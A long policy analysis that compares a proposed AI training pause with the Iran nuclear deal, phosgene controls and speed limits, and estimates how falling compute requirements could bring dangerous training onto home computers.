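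Under the Iran nuclear deal, Iran could enrich uranium only to 3.67% and keep no more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride gas at that level, both for 15 years, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program*. For 10 years, it could enrich with no more than 5,060 centrifuges. The permitted gas would have contained a little over 7 kg of uranium-235, less than a third of the amount in one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium. The Arms Control Association's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2021) puts the breakout time at two to three months before the negotiations and twelve months under the deal.

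The AI proposal would set its ceiling in the same way. Officials would estimate how long a skilled and well-funded team would need to get from permitted AI to dangerous AI, rather than judge whether a given model is dangerous. The proposal defines dangerous AI as a system that can improve itself without human help or enable attacks with biological weapons. It recommends a breakout time of at least two to three years. According to the proposal, estimates for AI are so uncertain that officials should aim for three years to be confident of getting one.

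Officials could lengthen the breakout time by lowering the ceiling on capability, which gives a cheat further to go, or the cap on chips, which slows the cheat down. A pause that permits a stronger model but only *N* chips per owner might therefore be as safe as one that permits a weaker model and 2*N* chips. If someone published a better training method, officials could restore the breakout time by tightening either limit. They might even order companies to destroy the weights of their strongest models, which the proposal suggests doing at the outset for OpenAI's GPT-6, among others.

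The proposal also says where the comparison fails:

- Existing AI models help researchers build the next ones, so progress speeds up near the danger level. Half the uranium for a bomb doesn't help anyone enrich the other half.
- Iran had no bomb when it signed, whereas companies already own a large and poorly monitored stock of AI chips.
- On the other hand, nuclear suppliers generally have competitors in other countries, while ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. It produces about 60 a year, at $200–400 million each, and officials can trace sales of that size easily.

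The contrast about speeding up is less sharp than it looks. Most of the work of enrichment comes at the beginning, because a plant has to remove so much uranium-238 from the natural material. With the standard formula, and assuming that the plant's waste still contains 0.3% uranium-235, one can work out how much of the effort needed for 90% uranium is already complete at lower levels:

| Enrichment level | Share of the work already done |
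|---|---|
| 3.67% (the deal's limit) | about 60% |
| 20% | about 89% |
| 60% | about 97% |

A country with uranium enriched to 60% is very close to bomb material, even though 60% looks like only two-thirds of the way there. This supports the proposal's main point that a ceiling should sit well below the danger level. But engineers can calculate how close a country is to bomb material from the size of its uranium stock and the number of its centrifuges, while no one has a comparable formula for AI.

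Negotiators of the Iran deal used the goal of a one-year breakout time to choose the numbers they wrote into the agreement, but the deal did not itself require that breakout time, as an earlier edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* notes. Inspectors had to count centrifuges and weigh gas, not estimate Iran's distance from a bomb. An AI treaty could likewise set numerical limits on chips and FLOP. If it instead required a two-year margin and let officials revise the ceiling whenever their estimate changed, developers would be subject to a judgement they couldn't predict or check, and the limits might not stay neutral. The proposal favours that flexibility, which moves it away from a hardwired pause and towards discretionary control.

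The proposal's plan to destroy weights would also achieve less now than it might have in September. According to the proposal itself, destroying weights can't set anyone back further than the best open-weight model, and Amazon's Ergo has since matched Claude Fable 5 in general ability.

The IAEA verified that Iran was keeping to the nuclear deal's limits, but the United States withdrew from the deal in 2018 and Iran later exceeded them. By December 2020 the breakout time was three to four months. In May 2025 American military intelligence put it at "probably less than one week", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). American officials also thought that a return to the old limits would no longer have restored the full year of breakout time, because Iran had learned to run better centrifuges. A lapsed AI pause would leave the same problem,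 since researchers would still know any better training methods they had learned.

The Israeli and American strikes of June 2025, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent, destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three known enrichment plants, but they also ended inspections there. Before the strikes, Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, according to Space War's *UN nuclear watchdog raises 'proliferation' fears over Iran sites*. It contained about 264 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the agency had been unable to account for the stock for a year and a half. The agency aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month. Bombing a data centre could likewise destroy most of the chips and leave everyone unsure where the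 rest had gone.

Another weakness of the breakout estimates was that they assumed Iran would use its declared plants, although the Congressional Research Service thought it would probably use secret ones. An AI breakout time would similarly depend on how many hidden chips officials assumed a cheat had.

The strictest nuclear inspections ever negotiated barely affected ordinary Iranians' privacy. Inspectors watched mines, centrifuge workshops and enrichment plants, and had no reason to enter anyone's home.

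### Phosgene

Phosgene resembles AI chips more closely than uranium does in one important way, because industry uses far more of it than any army ever did. Germany first used the gas against British troops near Ypres in December 1915, and phosgene probably caused most of the deaths from poison gas in the First World War. Today chemical companies make millions of tonnes a year. They turn it into ingredients for polyurethane foam, which fills mattresses and insulates refrigerators, and for polycarbonate, a tough clear plastic used in safety glasses. Most plants use the gas where they make it because transporting it is dangerous.

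The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has 193 member countries, sorts dangerous chemicals into three lists called schedules. Nerve agents such as sarin are in Schedule 1, which has the tightest controls. Phosgene is in Schedule 3, which covers chemicals that could be used as weapons but that industry makes in large quantities for lawful purposes.

A site with a plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in a year must appear in its country's annual declaration. The declaration gives production only in broad ranges, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, and describes what the product is for. If a site makes more than 200 tonnes in a year, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) may inspect it.

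These inspections are short and fairly rare. The OPCW picks sites partly at random and gives at least 120 hours' notice. An inspection can last at most 24 hours unless both sides agree to extend it, and no site has to accept more than two a year. Inspectors check that the declaration is accurate and that the plant isn't secretly making Schedule 1 chemicals. In the United States, the government needs a warrant if the owner refuses to let them in.

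Before an exporter can sell phosgene to a country outside the Chemical Weapons Convention, the exporter's government must obtain a certificate from the buyer's government. In it, the buyer's government states the quantity, the intended use and the final users, and promises that nobody will turn the gas into a weapon or resell it. Only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside the convention.

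Nobody monitors people who buy mattresses. A foam factory's customers can't turn the foam back into a weapon, so officials can stop at the factory gate. This is the strongest precedent for supporters of a pause, since it shows that governments can regulate a dangerous substance with huge lawful uses at the plant and leave consumers alone. (Controlled medicines are a less comfortable comparison, because pharmacies keep records on individual patients.)

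But the precedent supports a weaker measure than a pause, because the convention doesn't limit how much phosgene a company may make. A plant that doubles its output must declare more and may be inspected, but it doesn't need the OPCW's permission. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a register of large data centres with occasional inspections, which Plan A and many milder proposals also include.

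Another difference is that an AI data centre's output can be as dangerous as anything inside the building, and the customer may be the one who misuses it. A pause partly avoids this problem. If governments consider existing models safe enough to sell, they can treat the models' answers like foam made with phosgene and concentrate on stopping new training. But a customer who rents chips directly could use them to train a model, much as a stranger could misuse a foam factory's reactors if the factory rented them out.

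The thresholds also serve different functions. Far less than 30 tonnes of phosgene could kill a great many people. The convention's threshold, which applies regardless of purpose, can be that high because the convention also bans any amount of any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon. A hardwired pause has no ban based on intent, so it relies entirely on its numerical limits, which must be much stricter.

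A ban based on purpose has its own risks for liberty. Federal prosecutors used the American law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention against Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania woman who had spread irritating chemicals on the car, mailbox and door handle of her husband's lover. The victim suffered a minor burn on her thumb. In Bond v. United States (2014), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had not meant the law to cover such a local crime. A limit on quantity would not have applied to Bond, who had only small amounts.

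The convention's lists also didn't stop Syria from using gas. Syria joined in 2013, but OPCW investigators concluded that its air force dropped chlorine on the town of Douma in 2018, killing 43 people. Chlorine isn't on any of the lists, because industry and waterworks use so much of it. Inspecting declared plants does little to stop a government willing to misuse an ordinary chemical.

In the United States, a separate programme, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, protected chemical sites from terrorists. It began in 2007 and covered about 3,200 high-risk sites when it lapsed. The sites had to secure their chemicals, and the government checked people with access to sensitive areas against its terrorism watchlist. The programme therefore reduced privacy somewhat for workers and visitors, but not for consumers.

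The programme's authority expired on 28 July 2023, after one senator blocked a quick vote on an extension that the House had passed 409–1 earlier that month. Two years later Congress had still not restored it. Sites could keep up their fences and guards, but the government could no longer require them to. A separate Environmental Protection Agency rule on preventing accidents still applied to sites with more than 500 pounds (227 kg) of phosgene.

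The episode is evidence that security controls can end. It should also worry supporters of a pause, because the control lapsed by default even though nearly every member of the House wanted to keep it.

### The 55 mph speed limit

A speed limit is closer in form to a hardwired pause than the rules on uranium or phosgene are. It forbids driving above a set speed, whatever the reason for the trip. Aguirre's proposed ceiling on how many operations an AI system may perform each second is almost literally a speed limit. But lawmakers still make exceptions to speed limits based on purpose, since ambulances and police cars may exceed them in an emergency.

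The United States had a national speed limit of 55 miles an hour (89 km/h) from 1974 to 1995. Congress adopted it to save fuel after Arab countries cut off oil exports. The federal government enforced it by refusing to approve highway projects in any state with a higher limit, rather than by fining drivers itself, and every state complied.

The law was meant to expire by the end of June 1975, or earlier if the president declared the fuel shortage over. But road deaths fell from 54,052 in 1973 to 45,196 in 1974, and Congress made the limit permanent in January 1975. Safety had become the main reason for keeping it. Critics of a pause fear that it would also outlive the emergency that justified it. In 1987 Congress let states raise the limit to 65 mph on rural interstate highways, and in 1995 it returned the decision to them entirely.

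The limit caused only part of the 16% fall in deaths, because people also drove less during the oil crisis. In a 1984 study for Congress, the National Research Council estimated that slower and more even speeds had saved 3,000 to 5,000 lives in 1974 and were still saving 2,000 to 4,000 a year. The limit saved only perhaps 1% or 2% of the fuel vehicles used, and it added about a billion hours a year to the time drivers spent on the road.

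At the middle of the range, 3,000 lives saved, drivers spent about 330,000 extra hours on the road, or 38 years, for each life. People can disagree about whether that was worth it, but they had data to argue from. States later tried different limits and compared the results, although researchers disputed whether some of the drivers and police on faster roads had moved there from more dangerous ones. Governments can't set a ceiling on AI training by trial and comparison if the harm they fear would happen only once.

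The same difference affects enforcement. Most drivers on rural interstates broke the 55 mph limit, and some states hardly tried to stop them. Montana charged daytime speeders $5 for wasting fuel. The limit still saved lives because a modest reduction in average speed makes many crashes less deadly. But if one successful violation of an AI pause could be catastrophic, inspectors would have to catch nearly every violator, which is the main reason to expect them to be more intrusive than traffic police.

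### Cameras and limiters

Governments can enforce the same neutral speed limit in very different ways.

An ordinary speed camera uses radar or sensors in the road and photographs only cars that are going too fast, so drivers who obey the limit leave no record. An average-speed camera system has to identify every car. It reads each number plate at two points and divides the distance between them by the travel time. A car that covers 10 km in five minutes has averaged 120 km/h, but the system can't calculate this without recording the car at the first point, when the driver has done nothing wrong.

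In March 2019 a court in Hanover, Germany, halted such a system because the state of Lower Saxony had no law allowing it to record the plates of innocent drivers, even briefly. The state then passed one, and the system resumed that July. It deletes the data of drivers who kept to the limit.

However, operators choose whether to delete the records. British police run a separate national network of plate-reading cameras to find suspects and stolen cars. It collects tens of millions of records a day, which police can keep for up to a year. The cameras work much like those in Lower Saxony, but they produce a searchable history of where people have driven. The system's neutrality does not protect drivers' privacy, because it records everyone.

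A limiter inside a vehicle can enforce a maximum speed without reporting to anyone. The European Union has required limiters in heavy lorries since the 1990s, holding them to 90 km/h. The device needs no information about the lorry's location, driver or cargo.

The European rule for cars is gentler. Since July 2024, every new car sold in the EU has needed "intelligent speed assistance", which works out the local speed limit from road signs, maps or both. If the driver exceeds it, the car may respond with a sound, a vibration, pressure on the accelerator pedal or a gradual loss of power. The driver can override the system by pressing the accelerator harder, or switch it off for the trip. Most systems warn drivers instead of stopping them from speeding, and their basic operation doesn't require any report to the police.

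Some American states have passed laws allowing stricter speed limiters for fewer people. Since July 2026, courts in Virginia have been able to order them for some drivers convicted of reckless speeding, instead of suspending their licences. Washington State has passed a similar law that takes effect in 2029. These limiters generally use satellite positioning to find the local speed limit, so they can create a record of the driver's movements unless the law or the supplier prevents it. Lorry limiters avoid this problem because their limit is the same on every road.

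Regulators have the same choice with chips. Inspectors could log what every customer runs and search the logs for prohibited training, as plate readers do with cars. Or a chip could count its own operations and stop at a fixed total, as a lorry's limiter stops it exceeding a fixed speed, without revealing anything about the work. The second method intrudes far less on privacy, but it can't distinguish training from answering questions. That would require more information about the chip's task, just as enforcing each road's speed limit requires information about which road a car is on.

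Some proposed chip controls would need a new licence periodically, so the issuer could turn a chip off by refusing to renew the licence. A transport ministry has no such power over a lorry with a speed limiter. A chip's limit could be fixed at the factory, as on a lorry, so that no one could change it for a particular owner, but officials then couldn't tighten it if they had set it too high.

| | Uranium | Phosgene | Driving speed | Scher and colleagues' draft |
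|---|---|---|---|---|
| What officials count | Kilograms of material, and centrifuges under the Iran deal | Tonnes made in a year | Speed | Chips and FLOP |
| Main thresholds | 25 kg of uranium-235 for inspectors' detection goal, and 7 kg of natural uranium for small American users | 30 tonnes for a declaration, 200 for inspection | The posted limit | 16 H100-equivalents in a cluster, 10²⁴ FLOP in a training run |
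| Whom they watch | Nuclear sites and suppliers | Producers and exporters | Speeding drivers, or all drivers | Chip makers, data centres and AI researchers |
| What ordinary people keep | Electricity, ore and old glassware | Foam and plastics | Any trip at a legal speed | Existing AI services and home computers |
| Cost to privacy | Almost none for electricity customers | Almost none for consumers, some for plant workers | None with a fixed limiter, high if cameras keep every plate | Low for counting chips, higher for checking what they do |

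## Whether the limits would have to reach personal computers

Unlike a speed limit, a fixed limit on training compute protects less as time passes. Researchers find better training methods, so a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP produces a more capable model every year, and chip makers sell more computing power for the same money. After enough years, a home computer might be able to train a model that only a data centre can train now. Enforcing the pause would then require the kind of surveillance that the pause is supposed to prevent.

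### How fast the hardware requirement falls

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated how quickly better methods reduce the need for computing power. They used 1,324 scores from 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. Newer models usually benefit from both better methods and more compute, so the two effects had to be separated. Meta's Llama models helped because Meta had trained several sizes of each generation in the same way, so differences in capability within a generation come mainly from compute.

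Their formula is:

capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

Here *k* measures how much extra compute helps, and *b* measures the quality of the methods. On average *k* was 0.168, and among the leading models *b* rose by 0.297 a year. A year of better methods therefore had the same effect as multiplying the compute by e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, so the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year.

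Five years at that rate would shrink a run of 10²⁶ FLOP to:

10²⁶ ÷ 6⁵ ≈ 1.3 × 10²² FLOP

One H100 running at 40% of its peak speed does about that much in a year.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues' estimates ranged from no fall to a fiftyfold fall, depending mostly on which generation of Llama they used to calculate *k*. When they tracked the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models, their central estimate was ninefold. Scher and colleagues rely on an older threefold estimate, which covers pre-training up to 2023. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds a 16- to 60-fold fall per year between 2023 and 2025, including improvements in post-training.

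| Yearly fall in compute needed | Size of a 10²⁶ FLOP run after five years | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 33 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | 1 year |
| 9 times | 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP | 7 weeks |
| 16 times | 9.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 3 days |
| 60 times | 1.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP | 5 minutes |

The last row is hard to believe. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that the result depends heavily on a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Their developers are widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with a great deal of compute, so later models could easily match them with much less. The commenter expected the estimate to fall back towards earlier ones if those models were left out. Still, the difference between threefold and ninefold is enough to determine whether the limits would come anywhere near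 home computers during a five-year pause.

### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

Evidence from Anthropic suggests that methods matter more than outsiders had assumed. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent growth in models' capabilities. He disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. He still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

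His colleague Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP alone could miss some powerful models, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic has therefore recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers since June. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors. This claim flatters the company, but it also means that the lower threshold would probably bring more of its own models under regulation.

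The disclosure covers most but not all of the year's models. The strongest, such as Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, may have used more computing power.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called the news "really bad" for agreements that depend on verifying compute, and for Plan A in particular. Plan A would make companies publish their training methods, on the assumption that governments were watching every cluster large enough to use them. In its first year, however, governments would account only for the chips of companies with more than about 2,800 H100-equivalents. With the methods of 2026, a company just below that threshold would need nearly three years for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. After three more years of sixfold gains, it would need about five days.

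Plan A would close most of this gap later by moving nearly all chips into monitored data centres. A copy of a 2026 model would also be weak compared with the models that companies could legally train by then. But the example shows that a threshold that seems strict when it is written can become loose before an agreement takes effect.

### Why the five-year sum may mislead

The calculation assumes that research would continue at its usual pace during a pause. But a pause would prevent many of the large experiments researchers use to test ideas, and companies would have less reason to pay thousands of people to improve methods they could not use at scale.

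In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025), who also co-wrote the draft agreement, tested part of this argument. He listed 36 techniques that developers had used to pre-train the open-weight models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 or the earlier models behind them. He used each technique's original paper to estimate how many operations its experiments took and how fast the hardware was. He then asked how many of the techniques could still have been developed under various caps.

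The results suggest that caps alone would not stop algorithmic progress. If each project had been limited to eight H100s, or to the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, researchers could still have developed about half of the 36 techniques. The experiments behind the transformer, the design that most language models use, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. A single H100 at 40% of peak speed could repeat them in 28 hours. Nine of the techniques needed almost no computation in total, often because they only rearranged a calculation to make it run faster, though some of these still had to be tried on a large number of chips.

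The draft allows 16 unmonitored H100s, twice Barnett's cap, so it would have blocked at most about half of the list. His figures leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and everything that closed companies kept secret. Including these would raise the estimate of how much compute research needs. But researchers with less compute would have used it more carefully.

Research has also come to need more compute. Among techniques that needed a significant amount, the number of operations used in development grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the trend continues, the typical new technique in 2028 will take about 10²⁴ FLOP and 1,000 H100s to develop. A strict cap could therefore slow research more in future than it would have in the past. But Barnett warns that scarcity might also push researchers towards techniques that take little compute to develop and work well on small systems.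 Those techniques are the most likely to make dangerous training possible on a home computer.

McCandlish expects AI progress to speed up as models take over more algorithmic research, even if training runs grow little. A pause that left today's models in service would let people keep using them for that research, unless it also restricted what they could be used for.

A home computer might not benefit from every improvement, for two further reasons. Ho and colleagues assume that methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale, but they caution that the savings might grow faster at 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10²¹. Home computers also have limited memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, while the best gaming card has 32, and training a model takes several times as much memory as running it.

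### Training spread over many machines

A single home computer is the extreme case. People could also combine many small machines, which would make the problem arise sooner. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish two versions of this idea that policy discussions often confuse.

In distributed training, one company coordinates a run across several of its own data centres. OpenAI and Google had trained frontier models this way by mid-2025, partly because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place. This gives little reason to extend the limits to personal computers, since inspectors can visit several large sites as well as one.

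In decentralised training, many people contribute machines over the internet and no single body is in charge. By mid-2025, start-ups had pre-trained models with around 10 billion weights on chips spread across continents. The models did worse on tests than others of similar size, although the developers mainly wanted to show that the approach worked. Nobody had yet trained a model without any central coordination.

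Scott Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten that the largest decentralised training run so far was about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model, and that even this run used proper AI chips. If a frontier run takes 10²⁶ FLOP, the decentralised run took about 10²³. That is ten times the level at which the draft agreement requires approval and a tenth of its ceiling.

Folding@home, a project that simulates proteins on volunteers' computers, had about 280,000 graphics processors at its peak and was the first to pass 10¹⁸ operations a second. At that speed, it would perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in a year. Kryś and colleagues warn against applying this figure to AI training, which is a very different kind of work and would require the machines to exchange far more data. They also stress that decentralised methods change where the compute can be located but not how much of it a model needs,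 and they expect the largest companies to stay ahead.

A project like this has to recruit, which makes it easier to find than one person with a fast computer. A government could prosecute the organisers and block the project's software without searching its volunteers' homes. That would be less practical if a project needed only a few dozen people who already knew each other.

### Plan A's estimate for phones and computers

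Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on consumer hardware would take 5–10% of the world's current phones and computers. Alexander thinks a government the size of China's might barely be able to use that many devices, but not in secret. Small chips are also much less useful together than their combined speed suggests, because they have little memory and slow connections.

Plan A says consumer hardware would become a concern if its production was on course to reach about twice the present level. At current growth rates that would happen in the mid-2030s, or sooner if AI caused an economic boom. The plan would then call for limiting sales of ordinary devices, redesigning their chips so that they couldn't train AI, or both.

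Alexander explains this date only by the growth in hardware. Better methods would also reduce the number of devices needed. Suppose there are eight billion phones and computers, 5–10% of which is 400–800 million. If the compute needed fell sixfold a year, the same training run would take 2–4 million devices after three years and 50,000–100,000 after five, which is fewer than the graphics processors in Folding@home. The compute needed would probably fall more slowly under a pause, and a stronger model would need more devices, but the mid-2030s could still be too late to start worrying.

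### Why supporters want to restrict research

The prospect of having to monitor personal computers is the main reason for the research ban in the draft agreement. One of the three dangers Scher and colleagues describe is that the compute needed to train a dangerous AI keeps falling. If it fell threefold a year, ordinary consumer computers would eventually be enough. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and add that "it is certainly not morally desirable to do so". They argue that restricting the thousands or tens of thousands of people able to do the banned research would protect everyone else from a much wider intrusion.

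The second part is a sudden jump. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress at the threefold rate. A jump might give governments none of the years of warning that steady progress would. The third is that a quite different approach to AI could need far less compute than today's neural networks.

Several people raised the same fear about Plan A's rule that companies must publish their methods. One commenter on *AI 2040* thought that unrestricted researchers would probably discover and publish an algorithm that could make AI superhuman on modest hardware. In the discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a participant answered a related concern by noting that breakthroughs that work with far less compute than the frontier have been rare. That is reassuring for a three-year pause, but less so for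 a thirty-year one, which leaves much more time for a rare breakthrough to happen.

How many people a ban would affect depends on where the breakthroughs come from. If they require large teams and expensive experiments, a government could mostly rely on companies losing interest in work they can't sell. Some supporters expect this, and compare it with nuclear physics. Since the 1970s physicists have explored using lasers to enrich uranium, and most basic research on lasers is free of restrictions. Governments intervene when someone gets close to a working enrichment system. If they treated AI the same way, they would leave most of computer science alone and intervene when someone tried to publish a training method that was, say, twice as efficient.

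This comparison is less reassuring if one person with a good idea and a few chips can make a large advance, and Barnett's list suggests that this has often been possible. Officials would then have to monitor independent researchers, students and online discussions. Far more people are also interested in better AI than in better ways to enrich uranium. The legal obstacles to a publication ban in the United States would apply to the narrow version too.

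### Lowering the thresholds

Without a research ban, governments would have to lower the limits each year to give the same protection. At the threefold rate, the draft agreement's allowance of 16 H100s would fall below a single chip after two and a half years. After three and a half years, it would fall to a third of an H100, the capacity of a strong home computer. At the sixfold rate, it would fall that far in just over two years.

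Governments might not need to keep the protection constant, because the original limit includes a margin for error. But each time they lower the limit, it covers more people who individually pose less risk and have less legal help. Lower limits would lose a benefit that Caputo (2025) describes in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*: rules based on very large training runs have kept the burden on a few rich companies and away from users. If capable models no longer depend on very large pre-training runs, regulators will face more developers using a wider range of methods, and their rules are more likely to be either useless or excessive.

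Another option is a limit that doesn't weaken as training methods improve. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that companies set common limits based partly on pre-training loss, which measures how badly a newly pre-trained model predicts text. A model with a lower loss is generally more capable, whether the improvement came from more compute or better methods, and an inspector could measure the loss without judging any opinions. Kaplan welcomes shared measures of this kind but notes that pre-training loss doesn't reflect anything a model learns in later training. A limit on loss also wouldn't work against secret training at home, because inspectors can't test a model until someone hands it over.

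### Changing the chips in ordinary computers

Manufacturers could redesign consumer chips so that they train AI poorly. Nobody would have to inspect a home, and most people might never notice.

Hobbyists object that graphics and AI use the same arithmetic. A graphics card draws a scene from a new angle by multiplying long lists of coordinates by grids of numbers, and it trains a neural network by multiplying long lists of inputs by grids of weights. A chip that was bad at training would therefore be bad at graphics. Video editing, engineering and scientific simulations also use this kind of multiplication.

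The usual reply is that training needs more fast memory and quicker connections between chips than games do, so a manufacturer could limit those without limiting arithmetic. This would work best against large groups of gaming cards and less well against one person willing to wait. It would also hurt people who need the memory for other purposes, including anyone who runs a downloaded model privately.

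The capabilities of consumer and data-centre chips already overlap. IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* says that some gaming cards can do part of the work of data-centre chips, but American export controls mostly exempt them. One contributor to an earlier version of the draft treaty expected it to treat the most powerful desktop cards sold for AI as AI chips. A buyer would still be far below the 16-chip limit but might have to give notice of the purchase, so the rules could affect a few enthusiasts from the first day.

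Under a stricter design, computers would run only programs that an authority had approved. Supporters point out that iPhones and games consoles already work roughly like this, and some would require it only for AI chips that cost more than about $1,000. But a person who dislikes Apple's rules can buy a different device. If the law required the same lock on every powerful machine, that choice would disappear, and whoever approved the programs could refuse one for political reasons. Some hobbyists fear this control over software more than the confiscation of their current laptops, which nobody proposes.

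Technical locks can also fail. In 2021 Nvidia sold gaming cards designed to slow down when mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum, hoping to leave more cards for gamers. Nvidia accidentally released software that removed the limit from one model, and by May 2022 miners had found a way around it on most of the others. Physical limits on memory or connections would be harder to undo than software limits, but they too would apply only to new machines.

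### Taxing consumer hardware or freezing chips

Plan A's other suggestion is to tax phones and laptops or cap the number that companies may make. Under a cap-and-trade system, manufacturers would buy and sell a fixed number of production permits. Alexander emphasises that customers would pay more but would not need a licence. He expects the measure to be brief, lasting only until companies design chips that can't train AI.

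A tax doesn't invade privacy, because it doesn't reveal what anyone does with a computer. But it would burden nearly everyone, especially people who can barely afford a computer. A tax that deters a student would also do little to deter someone determined to train a dangerous model.

Governments could instead stop chips from improving. The draft agreement already restricts research into faster AI chips, and a wider freeze would also cover the processors in phones, cars and medical scanners. Like a tax, it would need no surveillance of users. But the loss would grow every year as people went without better devices, and existing machines would be no less powerful.

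| Response | Who bears the cost | Loss of privacy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower thresholds | Universities and small companies first, then owners of strong home computers | Rises with each reduction | Small clusters are hard to find |
| Research ban | Thousands of AI researchers, possibly many more | High for researchers, low for others | An idea can spread from any country |
| Consumer chips with less memory and slower links | Some gamers, scientists and people who run their own models | None | Old machines keep their abilities |
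| Consumer chips that run only approved programs | Everyone with a powerful computer | Low if the chips don't report on their owners | Gives the approving authority great power |
| Tax or cap on consumer hardware | Nearly everyone, especially the poor | None | Does little to stop a determined person |
| Halt to chip improvement | Nearly everyone | None | Doesn't stop better methods |

Of these measures, limits on memory and connections seem to intrude least on privacy. People keep their computers for a long time, so the limits would take years to have much effect, and a government would have to start well before home training became possible.

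### How long a pause could last

The time before home computers become a problem depends on four quantities. *D* is the compute needed to train a dangerous model with the methods available when the pause begins, and *H* is the amount that a home computer can do in a year. Better methods reduce the compute needed by a factor of *g* each year, and better chips multiply what a home computer can do by a factor of *h*. Then:

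years = ln(*D* ÷ *H*) ÷ ln(*g* × *h*)

A home computer with a third of an H100's capacity, running at 40% of its peak, does about 4.2 × 10²¹ FLOP in a year. For *h*, Barnett cites an estimate that the training compute available for a given price grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year. The table assumes that memory is no obstacle, which favours anyone trying to evade the limits. Its 1.5-fold row only illustrates what a successful research ban might achieve, because nobody has measured the effect of one.

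| Yearly fall in compute needed | 10²⁶ FLOP model, chips improving | 10²⁶ FLOP model, chips frozen | 10²⁸ FLOP model, chips improving | 10²⁸ FLOP model, chips frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sixfold | 5 years | 6 years | 7 years | 8 years |
| Threefold | 7 years | 9 years | 11 years | 13 years |
| 1.5-fold | 15 years | 25 years | 22 years | 36 years |
| None | 38 years | Never | 56 years | Never |

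The columns for 10²⁸ FLOP are probably more relevant, because open-weight models have already caught up with Claude Fable 5 in general ability, and someone who trained a similar model at home would add little to the danger. On that basis, a pause that did not slow research could last roughly 7 to 13 years before a single home computer became a threat. At 16-fold a year, the low end of MIRI's estimate, it could last only about five years.

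Freezing chips makes little difference while methods improve quickly. It adds about one year of delay for the stronger model at the sixfold rate, compared with 14 years at the 1.5-fold rate. A government that couldn't restrain research would therefore gain very little from stopping everyone's phones and laptops from getting faster.

Sixteen unmonitored H100s have 48 times the capacity of the home computer in the example. With chips frozen, their owners would reach the danger point about two years before the home computer's owner at the sixfold rate, and three and a half years before at the threefold rate. Universities and small companies would therefore face tighter limits well before households did. Officials would want a margin for surprises, so they would have to act some years before the dates in the table.

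Whether a pause is still the less intrusive choice at that point depends on the alternative. If training had continued and companies had published the weights, home computers could be running a dangerous model about two years after it first appeared at the frontier. Compared with that, a pause would delay the question of home monitoring by at least several years. A pause has less of an advantage over supervised training with a ban on publishing weights. Home training would become possible under that policy too, and probably sooner, because research would continue. But governments would have stronger AI than under a pause to defend against whatever people trained at home.

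Scher and colleagues think a halt of several decades may be necessary. Such a halt could leave personal computers unrestricted only if research slowed enough that methods improved by about 1.5-fold a year or less. A pause of about five years could probably do without a research ban, unless methods improved much faster than sixfold a year or someone made a sudden breakthrough. Anyone who values a researcher's freedom to publish as highly as a household's privacy may therefore prefer a short pause to a long one, even if the long one never restricted personal computers.
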